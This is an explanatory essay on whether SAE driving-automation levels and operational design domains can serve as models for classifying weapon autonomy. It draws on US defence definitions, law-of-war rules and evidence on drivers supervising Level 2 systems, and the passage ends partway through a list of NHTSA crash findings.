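# Driving-Automation Levels and Operational Design Domains as Models for Weapon Autonomy

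## What do driving-automation levels and operational design domains mean?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to continuously do some or all of the work of driving a vehicle on public roads. Engineers classify it by level, from 0 to 5, according to how a human and a machine divide that work. They also specify an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions in which the machine can do its share, such as certain roads, speeds, kinds of weather or hours of the day.

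Armed forces face a similar problem in describing weapons. Some weapons can find and strike targets that no person picked out beforehand, and governments have debated for well over a decade how to define and limit them. The driving terms are an appealing model because limits on when, where and against what a weapon may attack resemble limits on when and where a car may drive itself. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the driving terms are defined, which is more narrowly than everyday usage suggests.

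The reference text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, issued the first version in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021. SAE took most of the levels from an earlier scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one at the top. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on the 2021 revision and publishes a technically equivalent document.

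### The driving task and the fallback

SAE divides driving into three layers. Strategic decisions settle whether to travel, when, where and by what route. Tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake, how fast to go and when to check a mirror, come up during the trip. Operational actions are the split-second steering and braking corrections that an experienced driver hardly notices making. SAE calls the tactical and operational layers together the dynamic driving task, and the levels measure only that task, not strategy. Even at Level 5, a person or company still sets the purpose of a journey, although a taxi fleet's software may choose the route and even the destination to serve that purpose.

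The dynamic driving task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. SAE calls monitoring and responding together "object and event detection and response", and much of its scheme depends on who does this. A driver who sees a shape at the kerb, recognises a cyclist, gets ready to brake and then brakes has done all of it.

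Automation must also be sustained to count. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a car that has it can still be at Level 0. A car with conventional cruise control can also be at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed regardless of what the vehicle in front does. Adaptive cruise control counts because it responds to outside events by keeping a distance from that vehicle.

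The fallback is the response when the automation fails or the conditions it needs no longer hold. A human can perform it by continuing to drive. A machine performs it by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, pull on to the shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, or leave the traffic and return to its depot. The risk is minimal only in a relative sense, since a car stopped in a live lane is still in danger, and SAE accepts that the best choice depends on the vehicle's state and its surroundings.

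A system may be able to drive through a motorway traffic jam without help but have no safe way to deal with a crash scene at the end of it. Level 4 differs from Level 3 only in that the system can fall back to a safe state by itself, without relying on a human to take over.

### Who steers, who watches, who steps in

Three questions sort almost everything in the scheme.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who is the fallback? |
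|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system share | Human | Human |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when alerted |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 1 parking aid, for example, turns the wheel while the driver works the pedals. The driver watches the road and remains the fallback.

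At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed. The driver may not need to use their hands or feet for long stretches, but must keep watching the road because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. In SAE's terms, this person is still driving. A driver who stops watching the road still has that role but is neglecting it. Although this distinction is clearly defined, it has caused a great deal of trouble in practice.

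At Level 3, the system takes over monitoring from the person in the driver's seat. While the system is on, that person is what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who need not supervise but must respond to a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in SAE's terms and a "transition demand" in United Nations rules). The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request to give the person time to respond. SAE illustrates the required state of mind with a fire alarm, which people can notice without watching it. A fallback-ready user must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the system has sent an alert.

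Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition without human help in certain circumstances, such as when the road has an empty shoulder. They remain Level 3, with a human as part of the design, unless they can do this every time the need arises within their domain. If the human never responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, typically a controlled stop in its own lane. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it when assigning a level, because it begins only after the automation has disengaged or stopped working.

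At Level 4, the system handles the fallback without a human, so anyone in the car is a passenger and may sleep. A Level 4 motorway system will probably sound an alert as the motorway ends, because someone has to drive the remaining miles. If nobody responds, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE does not count the alert as a takeover request, because safety no longer depends on anyone answering it. The system may also delay handing over the controls, for instance in the middle of a tight bend.

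The three answers for Level 5 are the same as for Level 4, but Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. The system must be able to drive anywhere on the roads of its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage. In a white-out or on a flooded road, a Level 5 car would still stop and wait for conditions to improve, as a sensible person would.

### The operational design domain

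SAE defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include, among other things, environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that collects parts at a fenced-off sea port and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only.

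A feature has a single operational design domain (ODD), however many variables define it, and all of them must meet the design criteria at once. A feature designed for dry motorways in daylight is outside its ODD on a dry motorway at night. An ODD exit occurs when actual conditions stop meeting the design criteria.

In practice, the edge of an ODD can be blurred. SAE describes a Level 3 feature that needs clearly visible lane markings and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues by using its digital map or following the car ahead until the markings return. Later, the markings disappear for longer, and it issues a takeover request. The automated system itself determines that only the second gap requires a fallback. An ODD that depends on changeable conditions is therefore only as reliable as the system's ability to detect when those conditions no longer hold.

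Whether a feature must enforce its own ODD depends on its level. By SAE's definition, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor their own limits while they are on and are designed so that they cannot be switched on outside those limits. SAE has no such requirement for Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 feature also has an ODD, but the driver may be solely responsible for keeping the car inside it. Knowing that a system has an ODD is therefore not very informative without also knowing who or what enforces it.

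ISO 34503, a standard published in 2023, provides a full catalogue of conditions for automated driving, which SAE does not. It groups them under three headings. Scenery covers stationary features: the type of zone, the lanes and road surface, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as smoke or dust, lighting, and connectivity, which includes satellite positioning. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle's own movement, especially its speed. A manufacturer can use these headings to state what the design allows, for example dual carriageways without roundabouts, rain up to a certain intensity, and speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour. Testers can then build scenarios from the same conditions.

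An ODD usually reflects the limits of the technology, but SAE notes that manufacturers may also set one for business reasons, such as expected revenue or how much risk they are willing to accept. A system with a narrow ODD might therefore work perfectly well in other conditions.

### Two axes

SAE describes the division of roles and the range of conditions as independent of each other, and admits that its numbering combines the two for simplicity. A parking aid and a city-wide taxi service can share a level even though the taxi service operates in a much wider range of conditions, so the levels are not a ranking of capability.

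| | Narrow domain | Wide domain |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: a human watches the road | A parking aid that steers and brakes into a bay while the driver supervises | Lane centring and distance keeping on almost any road |
| Level 4: the system watches and is its own fallback | A shuttle that runs slowly along one street in daylight | A driverless taxi that covers a whole city by day and night |

The shuttle has a higher level but a much narrower ODD. Airport people movers have run for decades at what SAE would call Level 4, on closed tracks where no pedestrian can wander in and the weather hardly matters. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in the rain is far harder to build. The level alone is therefore not enough to describe a feature at Levels 1 to 4. SAE asks for the level and the ODD together and calls the pair a usage specification, such as "Level 4, at low speed,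 in these city-centre streets". From "Level 4" alone, a listener learns mainly that nobody needs to be ready to take the wheel.

### What a level does not tell anyone

Strictly speaking, a level describes a driving-automation feature rather than a whole car, and one car can have features at several levels. SAE gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner can also turn all of these off and drive at Level 0. The person behind the wheel may therefore have three or four different roles in one afternoon. Only in a vehicle built solely for driverless operation does the feature's level also describe the vehicle.

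The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, which reflects the design intention. SAE acknowledges that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level from outside. A Level 3 feature therefore remains Level 3 even if its user falls asleep, and the sleeping user is still the designated fallback. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road trials, even with a test driver on board supervising the whole time.

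A level does not certify safety either. SAE writes that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance, and that it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe because it fails to meet the definition of Level 4. The numbers are names for arrangements, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 in SAE's scheme, and there is no Level 2.5. A poor Level 4 system and an excellent one carry the same label, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

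SAE also advises against the words "autonomous" and "control", which are both central to the debate about weapons. It avoids "autonomous" because some people use it only for Level 5 and others for every level, and because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. It avoids "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public each mean something different by it.

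### Autonomous weapons and the rules of attack

Military policy uses the word "autonomous" anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The American definition is the usual starting point. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

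A weapon can meet this definition under human supervision. The Department's subcategory of operator-supervised autonomous weapons covers designs that let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. These weapons are still autonomous because they need no human input between activation and attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one whose makers intend it to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It still qualifies if it tracks targets, ranks the ones the operator has chosen, times the shot and steers itself to the target. A homing missile that locks on after launch can also qualify, if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

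Much then depends on what counts as choosing a target. The Department counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank, which is only a type. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one at a time and still count as semi-autonomous.

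Existing weapons are also hard to classify. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. The two definitions do not quite fit together, because autonomy is defined by what a weapon can do and semi-autonomy by what its makers and users intend. The Department partly addresses this by requiring senior officials to review most weapons that have an autonomous mode, even if they also have a semi-autonomous mode.

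Sources also disagree about Russia's V2U drone. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that it can find and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy and that the V2U has come closest, though the paper elsewhere refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems". It mainly argues that the definition of autonomy should cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, as well as the weapons themselves.

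The definitions above date from January 2023, and the American wording may change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced an order for an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. CSIS reports that the memorandum of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days for the update and required a review every year after that.

The law of war governs the use of every category of weapon, and the Department of Defense makes the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon responsible for complying with that law. Four basic rules recur in discussions of autonomous weapons. Their best-known written form is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but states widely accept the core of these rules as customary law.

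- Distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones.
- Under proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that attackers expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions are the steps that those who plan or carry out an attack must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
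- Persons out of combat (*hors de combat* in the legal texts) are fighters who have surrendered, who are in enemy hands, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless; nobody may attack them so long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

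## What happens when the driving levels are applied to weapons?

SAE's levels are based on who performs the dynamic driving task, so a weapon version needs its own task, here called the engagement task. It has five parts: finding a possible target, identifying it, selecting it for attack, firing, and assessing the result. A gun crew does all five when it spots a shape in a treeline, recognises it as a howitzer, chooses it over a nearby truck, shells it and checks the damage through a drone's camera. For a guided weapon, firing includes the flight to the target.

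The driving levels are hard to apply to weapons because it is unclear whether selecting a target is part of the task. SAE excludes strategic choices, such as where to go, from the driving task. Deciding whether to fight, and in which area, is also strategic, but target selection is harder to classify because a missile's target is also its destination. If target selection counts as strategy, an ordinary homing missile performs all of the remaining task and scores as high as a driverless taxi, but if selection is part of the task, the same missile scores in the middle of the scale. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on target selection, which is a good reason to include selection in the task, but the driving standard contains no guidance either way.

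When applied to weapons, SAE's three questions become who steers and fires the weapon, who picks the target and watches its surroundings, and who acts when the weapon fails or conditions change. The scale below is an unofficial illustration. Its grades are called "steps" to distinguish them from SAE's levels.

| Step | Who steers and fires? | Who picks the target and watches? | Who is the fallback? |
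|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and weapon share | Human | Human |
| 2 | Weapon | Human | Human |
| 3 | Weapon | Weapon | Human, when alerted |
| 4 | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, within set conditions |
| 5 | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, wherever a trained soldier could fight |

A rifle is at Step 0. A stabilised tank gun, which holds its aim over rough ground while the gunner chooses the target and shoots, is at Step 1. A Step 2 weapon carries out the attack itself, on a target that a person chose and keeps watching. A Step 3 weapon searches for targets and alerts an operator when it encounters conditions it was not designed for. In those conditions, a Step 4 weapon makes itself safe without an operator's help. No weapon in service comes close to Step 5.

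### Four weapons on the scale

| Weapon | Who steers and fires? | Who picks the target and watches? | Who is the fallback? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile without a data link | Missile | Planners before launch, nobody afterwards | Nobody | 2, roughly |
| Drone that holds a lock on a target its pilot chose | Drone | Pilot, while the video link lasts | Pilot, while the link lasts | 2 |
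| Loitering anti-radar munition | Munition | Munition | Munition, if it can make itself safe | 4 |
| Moored naval mine | Mine | Mine | Mine, if it goes dead on breaking loose | 4 |

Guided missiles have used some form of automatic recognition for decades. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes an early system on the Tomahawk cruise missile that scans the ground and matches it to stored images, which helps the missile navigate and find its target. Planners choose the target before launch and the missile steers itself, which suggests Step 2. But Step 2 also requires a person to keep watching. A missile with no data link is designed to fly without that person, unlike a car whose driver neglects to watch the road. Nobody will notice if a bus parks beside the target after launch, and nobody could divert the missile if they did.

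The drone in the table is now a common weapon in Ukraine. A pilot flies it by live video until the target is in sight and confirms the target, then software flies the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls this last-mile navigation. A module that does this, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, adds about $70 to the price of a drone, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. It recognises the outline of a particular vehicle and steers for the middle, while cruder systems track a patch of pixels and may drift off the target as the drone gets closer.

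Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lose the video feed just before impact. Until then the pilot is watching, and the drone is at Step 2. Once the feed is lost, the software flies the drone alone. Under SAE's rule that design intention sets the level, the drone remains at Step 2, even though its makers built the target lock so that an attack could continue without the pilot whom Step 2 requires.

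Two officers could agree on all the facts about a launch of Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for and attacks enemy radars, and still grade it two steps apart. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2016) argues that the Harpy could count either as an automated attack or as an automated restriction on a human one. The first description seems to put it at Step 4. Under the second, a commander has attacked every radar in an area, and the munition narrows that attack to the radars it detects. The selection is then arguably human, which lowers the grade to Step 2.

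A moored contact mine reaches Step 4 with much less machinery. It explodes when a hull strikes it, with no operator involved. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines requires moored mines to become harmless once they break loose. A mechanical switch can do this, and the result closely resembles a minimal risk condition.

### Where the scale breaks

The mine's high score follows from SAE's logic, since a level records who does a job, not how well. Airport people movers also reach Level 4 with simple technology, but they run on closed tracks, and a minefield at sea has no such barrier. A contact mine will sink a ferry as readily as a destroyer. Ryan Bell, a US Army colonel, makes a similar point about land mines in *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), which he wrote as an Army War College fellow. Land mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and they escape human control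 once laid. A mine that responded only to the sound of one class of warship would discriminate much better than a contact mine, but it would still be at Step 4. The scale has a column for who identifies the target but none for how reliably, although much of the argument is about reliability.

A weapon's movement and targeting can also be automated separately. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon into at least four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. Precision-guided munitions automate mobility, the trigger and sometimes navigation, but a person does the targeting. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, stays where soldiers put it and detects targets with motion sensors, but its trigger is not autonomous.

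The driving levels cannot represent that reversal because in them the machine always takes over steering first, then watching, then the fallback. Either a human or a machine could do each of these three tasks, which allows eight combinations. Apart from the shared steering of Level 1, the SAE levels use only four. The sentry gun, with a machine that watches and a human who fires, has one of the missing combinations, and so does a missile that flies to a target its operator picked and destroys itself if it loses track. SAE would class a car that only warned its driver as Level 0, so by analogy the sentry gun would be at Step 0, even though a machine finds the people to shoot.

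Assessment causes a smaller problem. A munition that explodes on its target cannot check the result, so someone else must. SAE reserves Level 3 and above for systems that perform the entire driving task while they are on. A strict reader could therefore cap every one-way weapon, including the Harpy and the mine, at Step 2. The grades in the table hold only if assessment does not count as part of the task for such weapons.

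The fallback is harder to apply to weapons. Unlike a Level 3 car, a munition in its last seconds has no fallback user, because even an operator watching a screen has too little time to understand the situation and act. The term "minimal risk condition" suits a car stopped at the roadside with its hazard lights on, but a live warhead has no equally obvious equivalent. It can explode early, dive into a spot its operators chose beforehand, or hit the ground without exploding and remain a hazard, and which of these is least dangerous depends on who is below.

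### Progress on the road, a problem in war

Even a scale without these faults would mean something different to its users. Firlej and Taeihagh used public documents from 2012 to 2018 to compare how two parts of the US government approached human control. In 2018 the Department of Transportation announced that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" a human driver. States such as Florida and Arizona allowed cars to run with nobody inside. Regulators who still wanted a safety driver generally saw that person as a temporary backup. Officials cared whether the system was safe and had little interest in preserving human control for its own sake.

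The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon could not complete an attack within the time its operators intended, it had to stop or seek further human input, which is the directive's closest equivalent to a takeover request. Firlej and Taeihagh write that people in transport hope to remove the driver, while people in defence fear losing control over decisions about life and death. Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 is a car maker's goal, but in weapons policy the same move prompts objections.

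The contrast is imperfect because the American directive protects human judgement, not human work as such. A US delegation told other governments that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. The illustrative scale still places this weapon at Step 2, which looks reassuring, because a human formally selected the target. The scale records that a person filled the role, but not whether they had time or information to think.

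Some military researchers also regard the human as the bottleneck. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that demands for human control assume machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose that a commander set the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine act within them, as officers already do with trusted subordinates. Their reasons are that an enemy will try to cut the link to any system that needs constant supervision, and that involving a human in every decision loses the speed that made the system attractive.

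According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take its soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An officer who knows those figures will see a higher level of autonomy as progress, much as a car maker would. A diplomat negotiating limits may see the same level as one that should not be allowed. Both could use a scale to describe the weapon accurately, but they could not use it to decide whether a higher level is an improvement.

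### What people have borrowed

The most literal borrowings come from civilian flight. In *The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, Kumar, Derenick and colleagues set out six levels of aerial autonomy for the drone company Exyn Technologies. They turn the dynamic driving task into a "dynamic flight task" and keep the ODD, the fallback and the minimal risk condition, which for a drone might be a safe hover or a return to a landing zone. A racing drone is Level 0, and a drone that flies a planned route and avoids obstacles is Level 3. An earlier civilian scheme, which DroneLife (2019) published, follows the driving levels just as closely. At its Level 1, the drone never controls speed and direction at the same time.

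Exyn found that Level 4 covered too much and split it into three grades. At 4A, a drone senses obstacles and flies around them. At 4B, it can also recognise that an apparent obstacle is only dust and fly through it. At 4C, it uses what it senses to change its mission. For example, a search drone that finds a survivor stops exploring to bring medical supplies.

Exyn's definition of the flight task excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints, as SAE's does for driving, yet the human's part in those choices shrinks from level to level. The operator plots waypoints at Level 3, marks out an area at Level 4 and sets only a broad objective at Level 5. This matters little when the drone is mapping a mine shaft, but for an armed drone, the freedom to change the mission based on what it senses could include the freedom to choose whom to attack. Exyn's levels don't cover targeting, and they rest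 on the principle that a robot must keep people safe above everything else, even if the robot is destroyed. They could describe how an armed drone gets to an area, but a separate scheme would have to cover what it does there.

The Ukrainian drone maker The Fourth Law has its own scale. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that last-mile targeting is the first of five steps towards drones that fly whole missions without a pilot. The company's first module, TFL-1, steers a drone into a target that the operator selected, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that a module for autonomous bombing, TFL-2, followed in 2025. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use a drone with TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, Stanislavova (2026) reported on 2 December that the company had absorbed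 its sister firm, a maker of thermal cameras. The company's scale may therefore become more familiar. But its first step corresponds to Step 2 on the illustrative scale, so "two" could refer to quite different machines depending on which scale is used.

This ladder is one company's road map. CSIS found no formal definition of autonomy in Ukrainian law or policy, and the armed forces sort their drones by frame, payload and, above all, propeller diameter. Manufacturers usually develop one function at a time and sell it as a module about the size of a bar of soap. One module may recognise targets while another handles the final approach, and both can fit many kinds of drone. A buyer needs to know which functions a drone has, and a single number would hide this.

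Bell's proposal to the US military sets out three tiers of autonomy for drones. In the lowest, a person authorises every attack. In the middle tier, the drone attacks within limits that its operators set, and they keep oversight. In the highest, it selects and attacks targets with no further input, and Bell wants a strong presumption against using it except under strictly defined conditions. Each higher tier places tighter controls on the people who want to use the weapon, whereas SAE's levels impose no requirements. Bell also recognises that risk depends on the function, with navigation fairly low and target selection much higher, and on the setting, so a remote desert may justify more autonomy than a crowded city.

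This borrowing fits the purpose of weapons policy better than the other two, but its vocabulary conflicts with the Department of Defense's. Bell calls the middle tier "semi-autonomous", a term the department reserves for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that picks its own targets within preset limits would be semi-autonomous in Bell's scheme but autonomous, though perhaps operator-supervised, under the department's directive. A programme manager could therefore move a weapon into a less demanding category by using Bell's definition instead of the directive's.

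### Roles instead of "control"

The best argument for levels is that they give people a shared shorthand. Because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, many diplomats, engineers and officers use the phrase "meaningful human control" instead. Smith warns that "control" has too many meanings to serve as a shorthand, and that defining it carefully will not stop people from using the other meanings. SAE avoided the word for the same reason and assigned roles to the human and the machine. Smith similarly recommends describing the goals, inputs, processes and outputs of the whole weapon system and stating how much authority each human or computer has.

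The three questions are useful even where the level numbers fail. Anyone who fills in the row for a cruise missile has to write "nobody" under fallback, which is useful for negotiators to know and which the phrase "under human control" could conceal. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, rejected levels of automation in 2012 but, as Smith notes, also treated humans as working parts of a larger system.

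Role tables have their own weakness, however, because they don't capture how machines can hold humans back. Smith is interested in such restraints, including a geofence that stops a weapon from striking a hospital and submunitions that switch themselves off after a set time. A device that occasionally blocked a shot would leave a rifle at Step 0, just as automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, yet it might save more civilians than any change in who controls the weapon. Smith fears that too much reverence for human control could discourage such devices, and points out that few cars have speed limiters or alcohol locks, although both could make roads much safer.

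### A legal threshold instead of a ladder

British lawmakers based their law on a single legal threshold for self-driving rather than on the SAE levels. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended this approach in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), and Parliament adopted it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to do this safely and legally. The Act uses the word "control" only for the motion of the vehicle, which avoids much of the ambiguity that worried Smith.

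The threshold falls roughly between SAE Levels 2 and 3. Above it, a vehicle's authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and whether a "user-in-charge" must be present to respond to a takeover request. The Act keeps the most important distinctions in the SAE scheme without giving the level numbers legal force.

A weapon version of the driving levels might classify weapons by whether they can attack a target that no person has individually checked. The Harpy and the mine can, while the locked-on drone and the cruise missile cannot. The Harpy's classification doesn't depend on how its users describe the launch, because nobody looked at the particular radar it hit. The Department of Defense already has a comparable threshold in its definition of an autonomous weapon, and it requires senior review for most weapons that cross it. The threshold doesn't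 measure danger, so that has to be judged from the authorised locations and circumstances. A mine in a closed military channel for one week and a mine in a shipping lane for ten years fall on the same side of the threshold and differ only in their limits on place and time.

The British scheme's way of assigning responsibility would not carry over to weapons. When a car drives itself within its authorisation, the Act generally protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how it drives, and an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or developer, answers for the car's behaviour. Under the Department of Defense's rules, responsibility stays with the people who use the weapon, and Bell insists that a commander cannot delegate it to a machine, so a commander who launched an autonomous weapon inside its authorised area would remain answerable for the attack.

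## What did confusion over Level 2 cars show about supervising automation?

The safety of a weapon at Step 2 of the illustrative scale, like that of a car at SAE Level 2, depends on the person supervising it. Drivers have supervised Level 2 systems on public roads for about a decade. Most of the evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla has sold millions of cars that transmit crash data to the company, while most other makers rely on customers to report crashes.

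### Why good automation is hard to watch

The better a Level 2 system performs, the harder it is for the driver to supervise. A system that drifts towards the kerb every few minutes keeps its driver alert, but a better one may go for months without a serious mistake. By then the driver has spent hundreds of hours watching for something that never happened, and a glance at the phone seems harmless.

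Drivers' growing trust in a system can cancel out an improvement to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of cars makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its drivers miss one, which causes a crash. An improved system makes only ten such mistakes, but its drivers have come to trust it and miss two, so the number of crashes doubles. If engineers improve the system until it makes only one dangerous mistake every two years, there will be fewer crashes than at the start, even if drivers catch none of the mistakes.

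*Uncanny and Unsafe Valley of Assistance and Automation*, by Frank Flemisch and colleagues (2017), argues that safety rises as a car gives more help, falls somewhere between partial and high automation, and rises again once the car can deal with its own failures. The paper calls this dip the "unsafe valley", after the "uncanny valley" in robotics, where people warm to robots that look more human until the nearly human ones unsettle them. In the unsafe valley, the car works well enough that drivers relax, even though they still need to watch it.

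The paper's subtitle calls it a "first sketch", and the idea doesn't imply that every Level 2 car sits at the bottom of the valley. Designers can give the driver more to do, for example. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop steering, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund.

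### Names and what drivers believe

In 2018, IIHS tested whether a system's name affects how people expect to use it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes the telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, picked at random, without hearing the make of the car or what the system did. All five names belonged to Level 2 systems that required the driver's attention.

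IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reported that 48 per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33 per cent for any other system name. Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other names. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. That is true, since few respondents had any experience with such systems, but the survey was meant to isolate the effect of the name.

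IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a later survey that did ask owners, covering about 600 regular users of three systems, roughly 200 for each.

| System | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Hands |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% | Off the wheel for long periods |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | On the wheel |
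| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | On the wheel |

Names alone did not produce these beliefs, or Autopilot would have come top. Nissan's name had come second in the telephone survey, yet its owners were by far the most cautious. The design of Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, probably matters more than its name, and so may television commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the paper on the owner survey, warns that the results may not generalise because the owners also differed in age and sex. A name is therefore one influence among several, and it most strongly affects people who know nothing else about the system.

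Regulators have started to treat product names as a safety matter. In December 2025, the California DMV announced that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets but still needs a supervising driver. Tesla's website had described it as able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

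The California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had dropped the word from its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

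The military terms "operator-supervised" and "human in the loop" can exaggerate what the human does, much as "Autopilot" exaggerates what the machine does. An operator who has trained on the weapon probably won't be misled, but a minister who approves its export or a legislator who votes for its budget may know it only by its category. That puts them in much the same position as the people surveyed by telephone in 2018. How far the category would mislead them is unknown, but running the same survey on officials would be an inexpensive way to find out.

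### Supervisors who were not supervising

The most detailed evidence on driver attention comes from an inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using automatic steering. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the end, and its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the results.

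Investigators excluded 489 crashes because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car drifted out of its lane.

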